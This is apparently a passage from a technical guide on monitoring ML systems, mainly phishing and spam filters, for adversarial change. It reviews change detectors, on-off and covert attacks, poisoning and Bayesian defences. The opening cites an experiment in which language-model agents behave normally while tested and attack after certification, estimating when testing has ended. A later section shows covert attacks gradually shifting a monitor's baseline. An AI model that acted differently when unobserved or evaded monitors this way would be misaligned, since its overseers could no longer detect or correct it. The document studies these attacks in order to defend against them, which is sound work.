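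In the paper's experiment, the detector did better than the bound suggests. Language-model agents carried out simulated banking tasks while an attacker tried to make them break security rules. Without monitoring, the agents committed 12.00 violations per run of 24 tasks. A detector tuned to one rate reduced this to 4.71 and a mixture detector to 3.81, although the attacker knew the detection rule and could see the running total. Neither detector raised an alarm in 48 runs without an attack. But the mixture detector stopped most of the attacked runs early, so the agents attempted only 12.21 tasks on average. At the unmonitored rate, that many tasks would have produced about 6.1 violations, so most of the reduction came from attempting fewer tasks.

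A sequential test provides no evidence about what happens after testing stops. If a safety certificate is permanent, an attacker can behave normally until the system is certified and attack afterwards. In another experiment with the banking agents, attacks after certification succeeded in 96 of 192 tasks, while none of the 191 tasks without attacks had violations.

The attacker may not need to be told when the checks end. In the paper, a language model received signals about whether testing was still under way, and these were right 80% of the time. Its average estimate of the probability that testing had ended was 7% during the tests and 74% afterwards. An operator who labels a sample for a month after launching a filter and then stops is exposed to the same strategy.

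### Attacks too brief to accumulate evidence

Attackers can also use a stronger attack and pause it before the sum reaches the threshold. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) describes such on-off attacks against CUSUM and notes that the attacker controls the sum only on average because the measurements are random. In the running example, an attacker who raises the missed-attack rate to 6% about 41% of the time is still limited to 330 extra missed attacks a day in the long run.

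An attacker can finish a single burst before the detector raises an alarm. In one day at 6%, 800 extra attacks get through and the sum rises by about 5.3 on average, so the detector with a threshold of 9.90 catches the burst only about one time in five. With 400 labels a day instead of 200, it would catch more than half of such bursts.

For short attacks, the chance of an alarm before some deadline is a better measure than the average delay. Vasantam, Towsley and Veeravalli (2022), in *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of Transient Adversarial Attacks*, use it for a related case, in which the change is permanent but the attacker has a limited budget for disguising it at first. Spending more per time slot disguises the change better but uses up the budget sooner. Their detector is a Shewhart test, which adds up the readings of all its sensors in each time slot and ignores earlier slots.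 If the disguise lasts L slots, the chance of no alarm within K slots is

q_θ^L × q_0^(K−L)

where q_θ and q_0 are the chances of missing the change in one slot with and without the disguise. Under their conditions there is one best level of spending for the attacker, so the operator can calculate the worst case and choose the number of sensors to suit.

In one simulated case, 25 sensors brought the worst-case chance of missing the change within 15 slots below 5%. But the test allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm in every slot, and a detector that raised alarms at random at that rate would miss that deadline only 21% of the time. The analysis also assumes that the readings are independent and normally distributed and that the operator knows the attacker's budget.

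### False data that creates or hides a change

So far the detector has received correct data. But suppose the operator relies on user reports instead of a labelled sample, and during a quiet period attackers file enough false reports that 6% of passed inputs appear to be missed attacks. If they stop when the real attacks begin, the reported rate doesn't change.

Li and Yu (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Change Point Detection*, study such interference in a completed record rather than a live stream. They assume that up to a fraction ε of the data, always less than half, comes from distributions that the attacker can change at each time step. However long the record is, no method can reliably locate a change in the average smaller than about σ√ε, where σ is the standard deviation of the genuine data. If 1% of the data may be false, this limit is about a tenth of a standard deviation, up to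 a constant factor.

Li and Yu's method compares robust averages of neighbouring stretches of data. To compute each average, it finds the shortest interval that contains most of the values, so a few extreme values have little influence. They tried an automatic version on daily air-pollution measurements from Beijing between 2017 and 2021. An existing method designed to tolerate outliers found two changes in the original record, but after Li and Yu inserted false values, it missed both and reported a false one. Their method found the same two changes with and without the false values.

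Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, extend the theory to live streams. With 1% false data, the smallest detectable change is still about a tenth of a standard deviation if the operator knows only that the genuine data have finite variance. If the operator knows the genuine data are normally distributed, the limit falls to about a fiftieth, because extreme false values are then easier to distinguish from genuine ones. These limits also leave out constant factors. For moderate changes above the limit, the detection delay is of the same order as with clean data. Very large changes still take a few observations to confirm, since any single extreme value could be false.

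*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* tests what happens when poisoned data reach a system that retrains itself after each alarm. The paper used 12 streams of between one and ten million inputs. One attack changed 5% to 25% of the labels at random. The other inserted up to 100 batches of 250 artificial inputs, each batch imitating a coherent new pattern. The second attack did more damage, although 100 batches make up only 2.5% of the smallest streams. With all five standard detectors, the classifier eventually did worse than random guessing.

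The paper's own detector uses a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent inputs while giving less weight to suspicious ones, and it raises an alarm when the trend in its reconstruction errors breaks. On a stream of network-intrusion data, it scored 0.83 for robustness to changed labels, compared with 0.60 to 0.69 for the standard detectors, and 0.76 for robustness to false patterns, compared with 0.35 to 0.47. The score's definition is confusing because the formula measures a loss but the paper treats higher values as better. The new detector also ranked first in a separate comparison based on the classifier's accuracy. However, the attacks were random or generated in advance, so the results don't show how the detector would cope with an attacker who had studied it.

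### Open and covert attacks on the same monitor

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *ConfGuard*, tested attackers who knew the monitor. Their system checks the decisions of language-model agents that schedule engine maintenance. An attacker alters an engine's sensor readings so that the predicted remaining life is too low and the agent orders unnecessary work. An engine's remaining life can't rise, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use, so the monitor compares each new prediction with the last 30 it accepted for that engine and sends implausible ones to a human.

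They ran three attacks on 100 simulated engines:

| Attack | Engines where the alarm came before any harm | Healthy readings that led to unnecessary maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed disturbance for all readings | 100% | 14.2% |
| Adaptive, without trying to hide | 100% | 13.8% |
| Adaptive and covert | 0% | 63.8% |

The covert attacker moved each prediction only as far as the monitor would accept. Each accepted prediction joined the history used to judge the next one, so the monitor's standard shifted with the attack. A covert attacker with only one attempt, against a clean history, succeeded on 4.6% of healthy readings. The 63.8% is an upper bound because the simulation let the attacker place each prediction anywhere within reach.

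A filter's operator creates the same weakness by re-estimating the baseline rate of missed attacks from recent labels. If attackers raise the rate by 0.4 percentage points a month and the operator updates the baseline every month, the rate goes from 2% to 6% in ten months but is never far above the current baseline.

Making ConfGuard more sensitive helped very little. Using a history of five predictions, Arunkumar and colleagues raised the permitted share of false alarms from 5% to 20%. The covert attacker's success rate fell only from 87% to 78%, while the estimated cost of human review rose from $1.33 to $7.44 per decision.

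### What the defences cost

Random audits are probably the hardest defence to get around, because attackers can't tell which of the passed inputs people will check. The timing has to be unpredictable too, or attackers can pause until the audit is over. The drawback of audits is the amount of labelling they need. An audit of 10,000 inputs would detect a rise to 2.47% more than nine times out of ten, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. It needs as many labels as the daily sample provides in 50 days, whereas the two detectors in the earlier table take about 140 days to detect the same rise.

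When a defender monitors several different statistics, attackers must avoid setting off any of them. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, show that some streams can change without setting off commonly used drift detectors. Combining detectors helps only if they miss different changes. It also delays detection, since five detectors that share one false-alarm allowance detect a jump to 6% about 60 labels later than a single detector would. Hiding one of the statistics can have a larger drawback than this delay. Sethi and Kantardzic warn that attackers can evade a drift detector that was not designed with them in mind, but their remedy, a hidden second model, leaves the deployed model with fewer features.

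Keeping the threshold secret takes almost no effort but gives limited protection. Attackers who stay below the break-even rate don't need to know the threshold, because that rate depends on the two rates the detector compares, not on the threshold. They may also infer the detector's settings from what happens to their attacks. It is safer to use a detector whose guarantee holds even when the attacker can see its running total, such as the mixture detector, and to treat secrecy as extra protection.

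Robust averages can discard evidence of a change in attacks along with the false data. When only 2% of labels are missed attacks, a robust average may discard them all as outliers and give a rate of zero, and it could still give zero if the true rate rose to 6%. Robust averages work better on a score that shifts for most inputs when attacks change, but such a shift seldom happens if hostile inputs are rare. Li and Yu's basic method also requires the operator to specify how much of the data may be false.

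A reference set that incoming data can't alter prevents attackers from gradually shifting the baseline, but it goes out of date as ordinary traffic changes. Arunkumar and colleagues tried a compromise in which the monitor updated its reference only when a human inspected the engine. Inspecting every 25 cycles cut the covert attacker's success from 63.8% under continuous updating to 48.0%. Inspecting every 50 cycles raised it to 65.5%, because the old reference no longer matched the engine. A fixed reference set also weakens a conformal detector's guarantee on false alarms, as it did for Qian and colleagues' jailbreak detector.

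These defences do little against attackers who want the alarm to go off. In another test of ConfGuard, a disturbance designed to look implausible made the monitor send 96% of decisions to a human. The agent did nothing harmful, but it also did almost no useful work. Attackers could similarly send many harmless but unusual emails to set off alarms in a filter that monitors input features. The effect would depend on what the operator does after each alarm.

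## What to check after an alarm

An alarm shows only that the monitored data look unusual. If a detector gives a false alarm every 100 days and attackers change methods about as often, roughly half of its alarms are false, even before counting alarms from software faults or ordinary users. Before changing the filter, the operator should rule out a software fault, find out when the change happened, label a fresh sample of inputs from before and after that date, distinguish changes by attackers from changes by ordinary users, and measure the harm.

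### Faults that look like attacks

The first check is for faults, because it is often quick and retraining the model won't fix a fault. Security agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK give the example of an upstream system that switches from miles to kilometres (NSA, CISA, FBI, ASD's ACSC and partners, 2025).

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, mistook a fault of its own for an attack (Cloudflare, 2025). A database change filled a file for its bot-detection model with duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 features, but the new file exceeded the software's limit of 200. Cloudflare's newer software crashed, while the older version gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who used the scores to block bots would have blocked many real visitors. The errors came and went because the system regenerated the file every five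 minutes and only some of the database servers produced the bad version. Cloudflare's status page, which is hosted separately, also went down by coincidence. Engineers suspected a large attack and took a little over two hours to settle on the file as the cause.

An operator can look for such faults by running stored inputs through the current system. If the new scores differ from the original ones, the software has changed. If they match, the fault may still be in how new inputs are collected or labelled. New labellers or revised instructions can raise the apparent rate of missed attacks even if the attacks have not changed.

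### Dating the change and confirming it

The last CUSUM reset gives a single estimated date for the change, without a margin of error. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (Saha and Ramdas, 2025) shows how to get a set of plausible dates after an alarm from any detector. The method tests every date up to the alarm and keeps those it can't reject.

When the operator knows the distributions before and after the change, the test rejects a date if the labels just before it look too much like post-change data or the labels just after it look too much like pre-change data. With a likelihood ratio threshold of 40, each check has at most a 1 in 40 chance of rejecting the true date, so the dates that remain form a 95% confidence set. (The exact threshold is slightly higher, to allow for false alarms before the change.) In the running example, the set would typically stretch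 from about a day before the true change to about two-thirds of a day after it.

The 95% applies only to alarms that follow a real change. After a false alarm, every date in the set is wrong. The method also assumes one abrupt change, so it doesn't suit a rate that attackers raise gradually.

The labels that triggered the alarm can't confirm it. Even in a false alarm, the labels since the last reset typically contain about 6% missed attacks, because a run of labels with that rate is the most likely way for the sum to reach the threshold. The operator needs to label a new random sample of stored inputs from before and after the apparent change, leaving out the days when it's unclear whether the change had happened yet. Mixing the two groups and hiding the dates from the labellers prevents a change in labelling standards from looking like a change in attacks.

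With 400 new labels from each side, the operator would expect 8 missed attacks before the change and 24 after it. This is a rise of four percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.7 points, so the filter may be letting through anywhere from 260 to 1,340 extra attacks a day. Four times as many labels would halve the margin, but at 200 labels a day, even these 800 take four days, during which 3,200 extra attacks get through. It may be worth finding more labellers, or putting a temporary measure in place while they work.

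### New methods, ordinary changes and larger volumes

The new labels let the operator examine hostile and legitimate inputs separately. If only the legitimate inputs have changed, perhaps because a new customer writes in another language, attackers probably did not cause the alarm.

Missed attacks can also triple because attackers send three times as many of the same kind. In the earlier example of 2,000 attacks a day, the new method cut the filter's catch rate from 80% to 40%, so missed attacks rose from 400 to 1,200. If attackers instead send 6,000 a day by the old method, 1,200 also get through, but the catch rate stays at 80%. The operator may want a stricter filter in either case, but only the fall in the catch rate suggests that attackers have found a way around the existing one.

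For a filter's operator, the speed of a change is weak evidence of whether it is an attack. NSA, CISA, FBI, ASD's ACSC and partners suggest that slow changes are more likely to be ordinary drift and abrupt ones more likely to be attacks. But Cloudflare's fault was abrupt, and attackers who want to stay below a detector's break-even rate have good reason to move slowly. A manipulation with no innocent purpose, such as invisible characters in the middle of words, is much better evidence of evasion.

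### When the current decision is still good enough

Even a real, hostile change may not need a response, because the current filter may still be the best one available. *Deciding When to Decide* (Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu, 2026) formalizes this idea with RADAR, a method designed for decisions such as how to divide a city into police zones.

Let z0 be the current decision, P the distribution of the data, and f(z; X) the cost of decision z when the data are X. The optimality gap is how much more the current decision costs, on average, than the best alternative:

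Δ(z0, P) = E_P[f(z0; X)] − min_z E_P[f(z; X)]

The decision-safe set contains every distribution for which this gap is within a tolerance τ:

S_τ(z0) = {P : Δ(z0, P) ≤ τ}

A change needs a response only if an alternative would now do less harm than the current filter. Suppose a missed attack counts as 10 points of harm and a wrongly blocked message counts as 1. After the change, the filter misses 1,200 attacks a day, which adds up to 12,000 points. If the only alternative is a stricter threshold that stops 300 of those attacks but blocks 4,000 more legitimate messages, the harm would rise to 13,000 points, so the operator should leave the filter alone. If deleting invisible characters would stop 800 of the attacks and block only 200 more legitimate messages, it would reduce the harm by 7,800 points. Whether to respond therefore depends on which alternatives the operator considers, as well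 as on the harm from the change.

RADAR estimates the gap from a window of recent data. It uses half to find the best alternative and the other half to measure how much better that alternative is, because an alternative looks better than it is on the data used to select it. If nobody has written down how the decision-maker weighs different costs, RADAR infers the weights from the original decision.

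In a simulated stream, Zheng and colleagues changed only the variance of the data at observation 1,000, which left the current decision adequate. At observation 2,000 they changed the mean, which made it inadequate. A standard change detector signalled after both changes, but stopped each time as its comparison windows filled with new data. RADAR, with a window of 200 observations, did not signal after the first change and kept signalling after the second.

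They also prove that any mixture of two distributions in the decision-safe set is also in that set. A window that contains data from before and after a harmless change should therefore not trigger a RADAR alarm, unlike the mixed memory in Qian and colleagues' jailbreak detector.

Another experiment used images of clothing, footwear and accessories to represent demand for products, with shelf space as the decision. The harmless change replaced some kinds of clothing with others. The harmful one changed the best allocation of space but barely changed the cost of the current one. At the largest tested size of each change, the alarm rates over 50 runs were:

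| Test | Harmless change | Harmful change |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 6% | 68% |
| Any change in the images | 100% | 66% |
| Change in the average image | 100% | 14% |
| Change in the current decision's cost | 6% | 4% |

RADAR still missed about a third of the harmful changes, so getting no alarm doesn't prove that a decision is adequate. Zheng and colleagues call the absence of an alarm inconclusive.

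RADAR, run on historical data from Atlanta, first raised an alarm about the city's police zones in June 2016, nearly five years after the zones took effect. The city replaced them in March 2019. A standard change detector raised an alarm at every monitoring time, so its alarms would have given planners almost no information.

For a filter, the cost depends on whether each input is really an attack, so the operator would need labels for the data in the window. The result is also only as accurate as the assumed costs.

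### Absorbing mild changes in the inputs

A conformal test martingale raises an alarm at any lasting change it can bet on successfully, harmful or not. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, adapt the method to ignore mild changes in the inputs. When WATCH ranks a new example's score against earlier ones, it gives more weight to earlier examples of a kind that has become more common:

p = Σ w_i × [1 if v_i > v_new, U if v_i = v_new, otherwise 0]

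Here the v_i are the scores of the earlier examples and the new one, U is the random tie-breaker as before, and the weights w_i add up to 1. Each weight is proportional to how common that kind of input is now divided by how common it used to be. If emails in French become twice as common, each stored French email counts for twice as much relative to inputs whose frequency hasn't changed. WATCH estimates these ratios with a classifier trained to tell new inputs from old ones.

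The martingale then tests two assumptions together, that the same input still has the same chance of each label, and that the estimated ratios describe how the inputs have changed. A second martingale monitors the inputs alone and triggers the reweighting. Comparing the two gives a rough diagnosis:

| Inputs-only martingale | Weighted martingale | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Quiet | A mild change in inputs, which the weights absorb |
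| Alarm | Alarm | A change in inputs too large to absorb |
| Quiet | Alarm | A change in which labels go with which inputs |

In a test on medical spending data, the inputs changed after the 500th of 3,000 observations, but the model's prediction ranges still contained the true value at least 90% of the time. An ordinary conformal martingale raised an unnecessary alarm, but WATCH did not. On photographs, WATCH raised an alarm when most of the images had severe changes in brightness, but not when the changes were slight.

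Prinster and colleagues also measured how quickly WATCH detects harmful changes in the relation between inputs and labels. On three datasets, WATCH had an average delay of 116 to 190 observations, compared with 537 to 803 for a method that tracks prediction errors directly. But WATCH's advantage mostly disappeared when they used versions of both methods that limit only the ARL. WATCH then took 102 to 156 observations and the error-tracking method took 111 to 193. On one dataset, the error-tracking method was very slightly faster.

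None of these tests involved an attacker, and attackers can break WATCH's assumptions. Its guarantee on false alarms requires that new data not depend on the order of earlier data. An attacker who sends a message, sees the filter block it and sends a modified version creates that dependence. Earlier versions of the paper omitted this condition. The corrected version includes a three-observation counterexample in which a bettor can expect to gain 8.3% on a bet that should be fair.

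A more serious problem is that WATCH can adapt to a harmful change. Suppose the filter has always missed one kind of attack, and attackers start sending it three times as often. Those messages were always hostile, so the relation between inputs and labels hasn't changed. WATCH gives more weight to the stored examples of that attack, so the new ones don't register as unusual, and it raises no alarm while missed attacks triple. WATCH treats a change as mild if the model's uncertainty estimates remain reliable, even if the harm increases.

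WATCH's diagnosis doesn't identify who caused a change. A new evasion trick that makes emails look very unusual would set off both martingales, and so would a sudden influx of unusual but innocent mail. An operator can use WATCH to help explain an alarm, but shouldn't dismiss an alarm just because WATCH didn't raise one too.

### What attacks reveal about the attacker

If the change is hostile, the operator may want to infer what the attackers know, what they can do and what they want, to anticipate their next attack. *SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) describes an attacker by these three properties and searches for one whose best possible attacks are closest to the observed ones.

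For linear models, they prove that the attacks can't settle the question. Their attacker picks a change α to the input that maximises

αᵀM′ᵀWM′α

within a limit on αᵀCα. M′ is the attacker's belief about the model, W describes which errors the attacker wants, and C describes how difficult each change is to make. For any observed attack, and any choice of two of the three properties, some value of the third makes that attack optimal. One reason is that M′ and W enter the formula only through their product, so a different goal can make up for a different belief. The proof for capability is less convincing in practice. It sets C equal to M′ᵀWM′, which makes every attack that uses the full budget equally good, so the observed attack is optimal only in the sense of being tied with many others.

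The experiments show the same ambiguity. With linear models, SHERLOC reproduced the attacks almost perfectly but usually recovered little about the attacker. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the starting guess, its score for the attacker's capability fell from 1.00 with two input features to 0.07 with 16, even though it received part of the answer in advance. On some real datasets, its estimate of the attacker was less accurate than the starting guess.

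With a curved (polynomial) model, different inputs reveal different information about the attacker, and SHERLOC recovered the attacker's capability and goals almost perfectly on synthetic data. It was much worse at recovering what the attacker believed about the model. With 12 features, collecting more attacks barely helped, raising the score from 0.46–0.48 after 100 attacks to 0.49–0.50 after 5,000.

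An inferred attacker can still be useful for training a defence. Choi and colleagues compared models trained against attackers inferred by SHERLOC with models trained against the true attacker. When SHERLOC had to infer the attacker's beliefs, its defences achieved 89% to 100% of the improvement gained by training against the true attacker, and when it had to infer the goal, 72% to 105%. But in most of these tests, even training against the true attacker raised the average probability that the model gave to the correct answer by only 0.02 to 0.065.

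These results describe the attacker who produced the observed attacks, but are less useful for predicting what that attacker will do next. Suppose spammers add innocent words but never disguise their links. They may be unable to disguise links, or they may wrongly believe that the filter ignores links. Both explanations fit the observed emails, and in both cases a defence against added words works at first. But once it works, spammers who can disguise links will start doing so. A defence should therefore be tested against several attackers who fit the evidence, not just the one that fits best.

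SHERLOC also assumes that the defender knows the general form of the attacker's problem and has the original version of each altered input. A spam filter's operator usually has neither that knowledge nor the originals, and can describe the manipulations more reliably than they can describe the attackers.

### What the operator should know before responding

In the running example, the checks might produce:

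| Fact | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | 800 extra missed attacks a day, multiplied by the harm each one does | Moderate: 260 to 1,340 a day with 400 labels from each side |
| Type of attack | 20 of the 24 missed attacks in the new sample use the same manipulation | High for the manipulation, low for the attackers' aims and abilities |
| Likely duration | Weeks to months, judging by earlier campaigns | Low: attackers can stop or switch at any time |
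| Labelled examples | 24 missed attacks from after the change | High for the count, lower for the labels unless a second person has checked them |

A separate sample from the most recent day would show whether the attack is still under way. The surge of invisible characters in phishing emails lasted only about three months, so a defence that took four months to build would have arrived too late.

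Twenty-four examples may be enough to write a rule that removes a manipulation, but they are very few for retraining. Collecting 200 by random sampling would mean labelling about 3,300 inputs. Searching for inputs that resemble the known examples is faster, but it favours variants the operator has already seen, and the operator can't use the results to estimate how common the attack is.

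## Adjusting the inference step

Inference-step adjustments range from a new threshold to a model that keeps adjusting itself:

| Adjustment | Example for a phishing filter | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Move the decision threshold | Block emails above a 30% chance of being hostile instead of 50% | Blocks more legitimate mail that has nothing to do with the attack |
| Add a filter | Block emails with invisible characters inside words | Attackers switch to a variant that the rule doesn't cover |
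| Clean the input | Delete the invisible characters before the model reads the text | Can damage legitimate text, since Persian and several Indian scripts use such characters |
| Average over noisy copies | Classify many randomly altered copies and average the results | Works only for small changes and multiplies the computing |
| Switch to another stored model | Use a model that classifies a picture of the email | The other model has weaknesses of its own |
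| Update some parameters on live data | Readjust the model's internal scaling to each batch of mail | Attackers supply part of the data |

An operator can move a threshold or add a rule within hours and undo it just as quickly. But in the earlier harm calculation, a stricter threshold did more harm than good, while deleting invisible characters helped.

### Averaging over the possible originals

Cleaning an input and averaging over noisy copies are both special cases of one Bayesian calculation. Let x' be the message that the filter received and x the message before anyone altered it. An ordinary model scores x' as it stands. The Bayesian calculation considers every original that could have produced x' and averages the model's predictions over them:

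p(y|x') = Σ p(y|x) p(x|x')

Here y is the label, hostile or legitimate, and the sum runs over the possible originals. By Bayes' rule, the weight of each original is

p(x|x') ∝ p(x'|x) p(x)

scaled so that the weights add up to 1. The factor p(x) is how common the original is. The factor p(x'|x) is the adversarial channel, the probability that the original x arrives as x'.

Suppose phishers add the word "meeting" to a message to get it past the filter. Before the attack, 100 of every 10,000 emails are copies of the message with that word, and 20 of these are hostile. Another 250 are copies without it, and 200 of these are hostile. The model has learned both rates correctly, so it gives the first version a 20% chance of being hostile and the second 80%. The attackers then add "meeting" to 150 of their 200 messages without the word, so the filter now receives 250 identical emails that contain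 it.

| Original | How common | Chance of arriving with the word | Product | Weight | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With "meeting" | 1% | 100% | 1% | 40% | 20% |
| Without "meeting" | 2.5% | 60% | 1.5% | 60% | 80% |

The average is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 80%, or 56%. If the filter blocks anything above 50%, it passes all 250 emails when it scores them as received and blocks all 250 when it averages. Because the emails are identical, the calculation can't distinguish the ones the attackers altered, so blocking the 170 hostile emails also blocks the 80 legitimate ones.

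The true share of hostile emails among the 250 is 68%, not 56%. The formula comes out too low because it assumes that, for a given original, hostile and legitimate messages are equally likely to be altered. In fact attackers alter only their own messages, so all 150 altered emails are hostile, not 80% of them. Using a separate channel for each label corrects this:

p(y|x') ∝ Σ p(x'|x, y) p(y|x) p(x)

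The two formulas agree if the model is certain about every original, and they differ most when hostile and legitimate messages look alike.

Cleaning keeps only the most likely original. In the example, it would delete "meeting" from all 250 emails and give each an 80% chance of being hostile. Randomised smoothing, which averages over noisy copies of the input, corresponds to assuming that the channel adds random noise and that every original was equally likely beforehand. The possible originals are then distributed around x' in the same way as noisy copies of x', so averaging over either gives the same result. Arce and colleagues prove this equivalence. Smoothing doesn't require a description of the attack, so a new attack can't make its channel out of date, but it also doesn't use anything the operator has learned about the attackers.

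### Estimating the channel by modelling the attacker

An operator seldom has both the original and the altered version of a message, so the channel has to come from a model of how attackers choose their changes. Naveiro and colleagues' method, ACRA (adversarial classification based on adversarial risk analysis), uses the three features with which Rios Insua and colleagues describe an attacker. The attacker's capabilities determine which changes are possible, their goals determine how much they gain from each result, and their knowledge determines how likely they think the filter is to block each version.

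If a delivered message is worth 5 to the attacker, a blocked one costs 5 and each added word costs 0.5, the attacker can compare the options. Without an added word, an 80% chance of being blocked gives an expected payoff of −3. If a word lowers that chance to 30%, the payoff rises to 2, less 0.5 for the word, so the attacker adds it. (ACRA also models the attacker's appetite for risk, which this example leaves out.)

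The defender doesn't know these values, so ACRA draws many plausible versions of the attacker, finds the best move for each and counts the results. If 750 of 1,000 simulated attackers would add "meeting" to a hostile message, the channel probability for hostile messages is 75%.

The hardest thing to model is what the attacker believes about the filter. This belief may depend on what the attacker thinks the defender expects, which depends on what the defender thinks the attacker believes, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues stop after the first step and assume that the attacker's estimate is close to the probability that an attack-aware filter would give, with some spread added for uncertainty. An operator can roughly check the attacker model against the attacks found after an alarm. If 20 of the 24 missed attacks use one manipulation and the simulated attackers almost never choose it, the model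 is wrong.

### Early results on spam and malware

Naveiro and colleagues tested ACRA in the spam experiment described at the start, where attackers could add one word to each message:

| | Accuracy | Spam that got through | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, clean emails | 0.886 | 0.19 | About 0.07 |
| Ordinary filter, attacked emails | 0.761 | 0.50 | About 0.07 |
| ACRA, attacked emails | 0.919 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

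ACRA did better on attacked emails than the ordinary filter did on unattacked ones, mainly because it blocked less legitimate mail. Adding words was so easy for spammers that ACRA's model predicted they would alter nearly every message. ACRA therefore treated an email that looked like unaltered spam as probably legitimate. This gain depends on spammers behaving as the model predicts, and a spammer who added nothing might get messages past the filter.

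The simulated attacker's values were also the averages of the ones that ACRA assumed, which made the test easier for ACRA. When Naveiro and colleagues gave the attacker different beliefs about the filter, accuracy stayed above 0.87. They didn't test manipulations that the channel left out, which an operator faces after a real change in attacks.

When attackers added up to two words, ACRA's accuracy on three email collections was 0.904, 0.824 and 0.958, compared with 0.724, 0.534 and 0.800 for the ordinary filter. On the last two collections, the ordinary filter missed every spam message, while ACRA missed 31% and 6% of them.

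The computation grows quickly with the number of changes an attacker can make. An email with 15 of the monitored words has 16 possible originals if the attacker added at most one word, 121 if at most two, and 32,768 if there is no limit. At 1,000 simulated attackers per original, having no limit means about 33 million simulations for one email. Naveiro and colleagues sampled half of the possible originals, which typically halved the running time and lowered accuracy from 0.919 to 0.905 in the one-word test.

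ACRA works only with two classes and with classifiers that model how common each input is. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks A Bayesian Approach* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) removes both restrictions with a method called AB-ACRA. It draws possible original inputs x from a model of clean data, simulates what an attacker would do to each, and keeps those for which the result is close enough to the received input x'. These are roughly a sample from p(x|x'), and AB-ACRA averages the classifier's predictions over them.

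They tested it on a classifier that used 76 yes-or-no features to label programs as trojans, adware, viruses or harmless. The classifier's accuracy was 0.68 on unaltered programs. When attackers could change one feature of each malicious program, it fell to 0.52, and AB-ACRA raised it to 0.66. A simpler defence that averaged equally over every program one feature away from the one received also scored 0.52, so the whole gain here came from modelling the attacker. However, as in the main ACRA test, the defender's assumptions centred on the attacker's true values.

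AB-ACRA discards most of the originals it draws, and more as the number of features grows. The published version of the paper, *Protecting Classifiers from Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2024), therefore recommends moving the attacker model into training for large problems.

### Offline and online defences

In October 2025, Arce and colleagues extended the calculation to Bayesian models, which keep many plausible settings of their parameters instead of a single one. Both of their reactive defences use the stored training examples as the possible originals. For each parameter setting θ_s, the defence gives training example x_i the weight

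w_si = p(x'|x_i, θ_s) / Σ_k p(x'|x_k, θ_s)

and averages the model's predictions for the training examples with these weights. The channel includes θ_s because attackers who know the model can fit their changes to it.

The offline defence weights all parameter settings equally, on the assumption that one received input reveals almost nothing about the parameters. The online defence weights each setting in proportion to Σ_i p(x'|x_i, θ_s), so settings that make the received input more probable count for more. Suppose the chance of an attack is 90% under one setting and 30% under another. The offline defence averages these to 60%. If the received input is three times as probable under the first setting, the online defence gives 75%.

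The online defence works out new weights for each input and, despite its name, carries nothing over to the next. One sender's messages therefore can't affect how the filter treats anyone else's.

Both defences use the simpler formula that gave 56% in the phishing example, as AB-ACRA does, so they may underestimate the risk when only attackers alter their messages. They also need a lot of computation. A filter with a million training emails and 20 parameter settings would have to compute 20 million channel probabilities for each email it receives. For many attacks, the operator can't compute these probabilities and can only simulate the attack. Both defences also made the model less accurate on unattacked images, because averaging over so many training examples blurred its predictions.

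### What a change in attacks makes out of date

The calculation has three parts that can go out of date separately: the channel p(x'|x), the frequency p(x) of each original, and the model's predictions p(y|x).

If attackers just disguise the same messages in a new way, only the channel changes, so the operator can replace it and keep the trained model. In the phishing example, the attackers might stop adding "meeting" and start misspelling words instead. The only emails containing "meeting" would then be the 100 that had it all along, of which 80 are legitimate. If the operator kept the old channel, the filter would still give these emails a 56% chance of being hostile and block them all, while letting the misspelled messages through. The same model with a channel that describes misspelling would give the emails with "meeting" the correct 20% and could recognise the messages behind the misspellings.

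Since attackers often return to old methods, it may be safer to add the new channel to the old one than to replace it. Arce and colleagues describe such mixtures of attack types. The operator then has to estimate how often attackers use each type, and a mixture that gives too much weight to abandoned methods will block legitimate mail.

A change in volume affects the other two parts. If attackers send three times as many of the same messages, the 20 hostile emails that originally contained "meeting" become 60, while the number of legitimate ones stays at 80. The right prediction for that version rises from 20% to 43%. The operator can correct this without retraining by multiplying the model's odds by three, which turns 20 to 80 into 60 to 80. But if attackers start a kind of fraud the model hasn't learned to recognise, a better channel won't help, because the model would misjudge even the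 undisguised messages.

To find out which case applies, the operator can manually undo the manipulation in the missed attacks and run the restored messages through the model. If the model blocks most of them, it can still detect the attack and only the channel is out of date. If it lets most of them through, the model itself needs to change.

### When attackers know about the defence

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) raise the most serious objection to defences that do extra work on each input in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. They tested nine published defences for image classifiers. Seven cleaned the input with an optimisation procedure, and two adapted the model's internal state. The attackers knew exactly how each defence worked and could change each pixel by only a small amount.

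All nine defences did worse than their original papers had reported. In the largest drop, accuracy under attack fell from a reported 65.1% to 12.6%. Another defence dropped from 51.0% to 3.7% and took 518 times as long as the ordinary model to classify an image. The fastest of the nine doubled the computing time. Four defences made an already robust model slightly weaker. One defence raised an unprotected model's accuracy from zero to 33.7%, but models trained to withstand attacks did better.

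Some of the original results were too high because the attacks used to test the defences had failed for technical reasons. In one case, the researchers created attacked images for the undefended model and then tested the defended model on them. But their software returned the original image whenever an attack failed to fool the undefended model, so most of the "attacked" images were clean. When Croce and colleagues repeated the test properly, accuracy fell from 60.9% to 52.2%, below the undefended model's 53.9%.

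These results don't apply directly to a spam filter, whose attackers rarely know its parameters. They also measure how well a defence holds up after attackers have adapted to it, whereas an operator who has just found a new attack first needs to stop it in its present form. A simple cleaning rule may do that well for a few weeks, but the results are a good reason to treat the rule as temporary and to keep the detector running.

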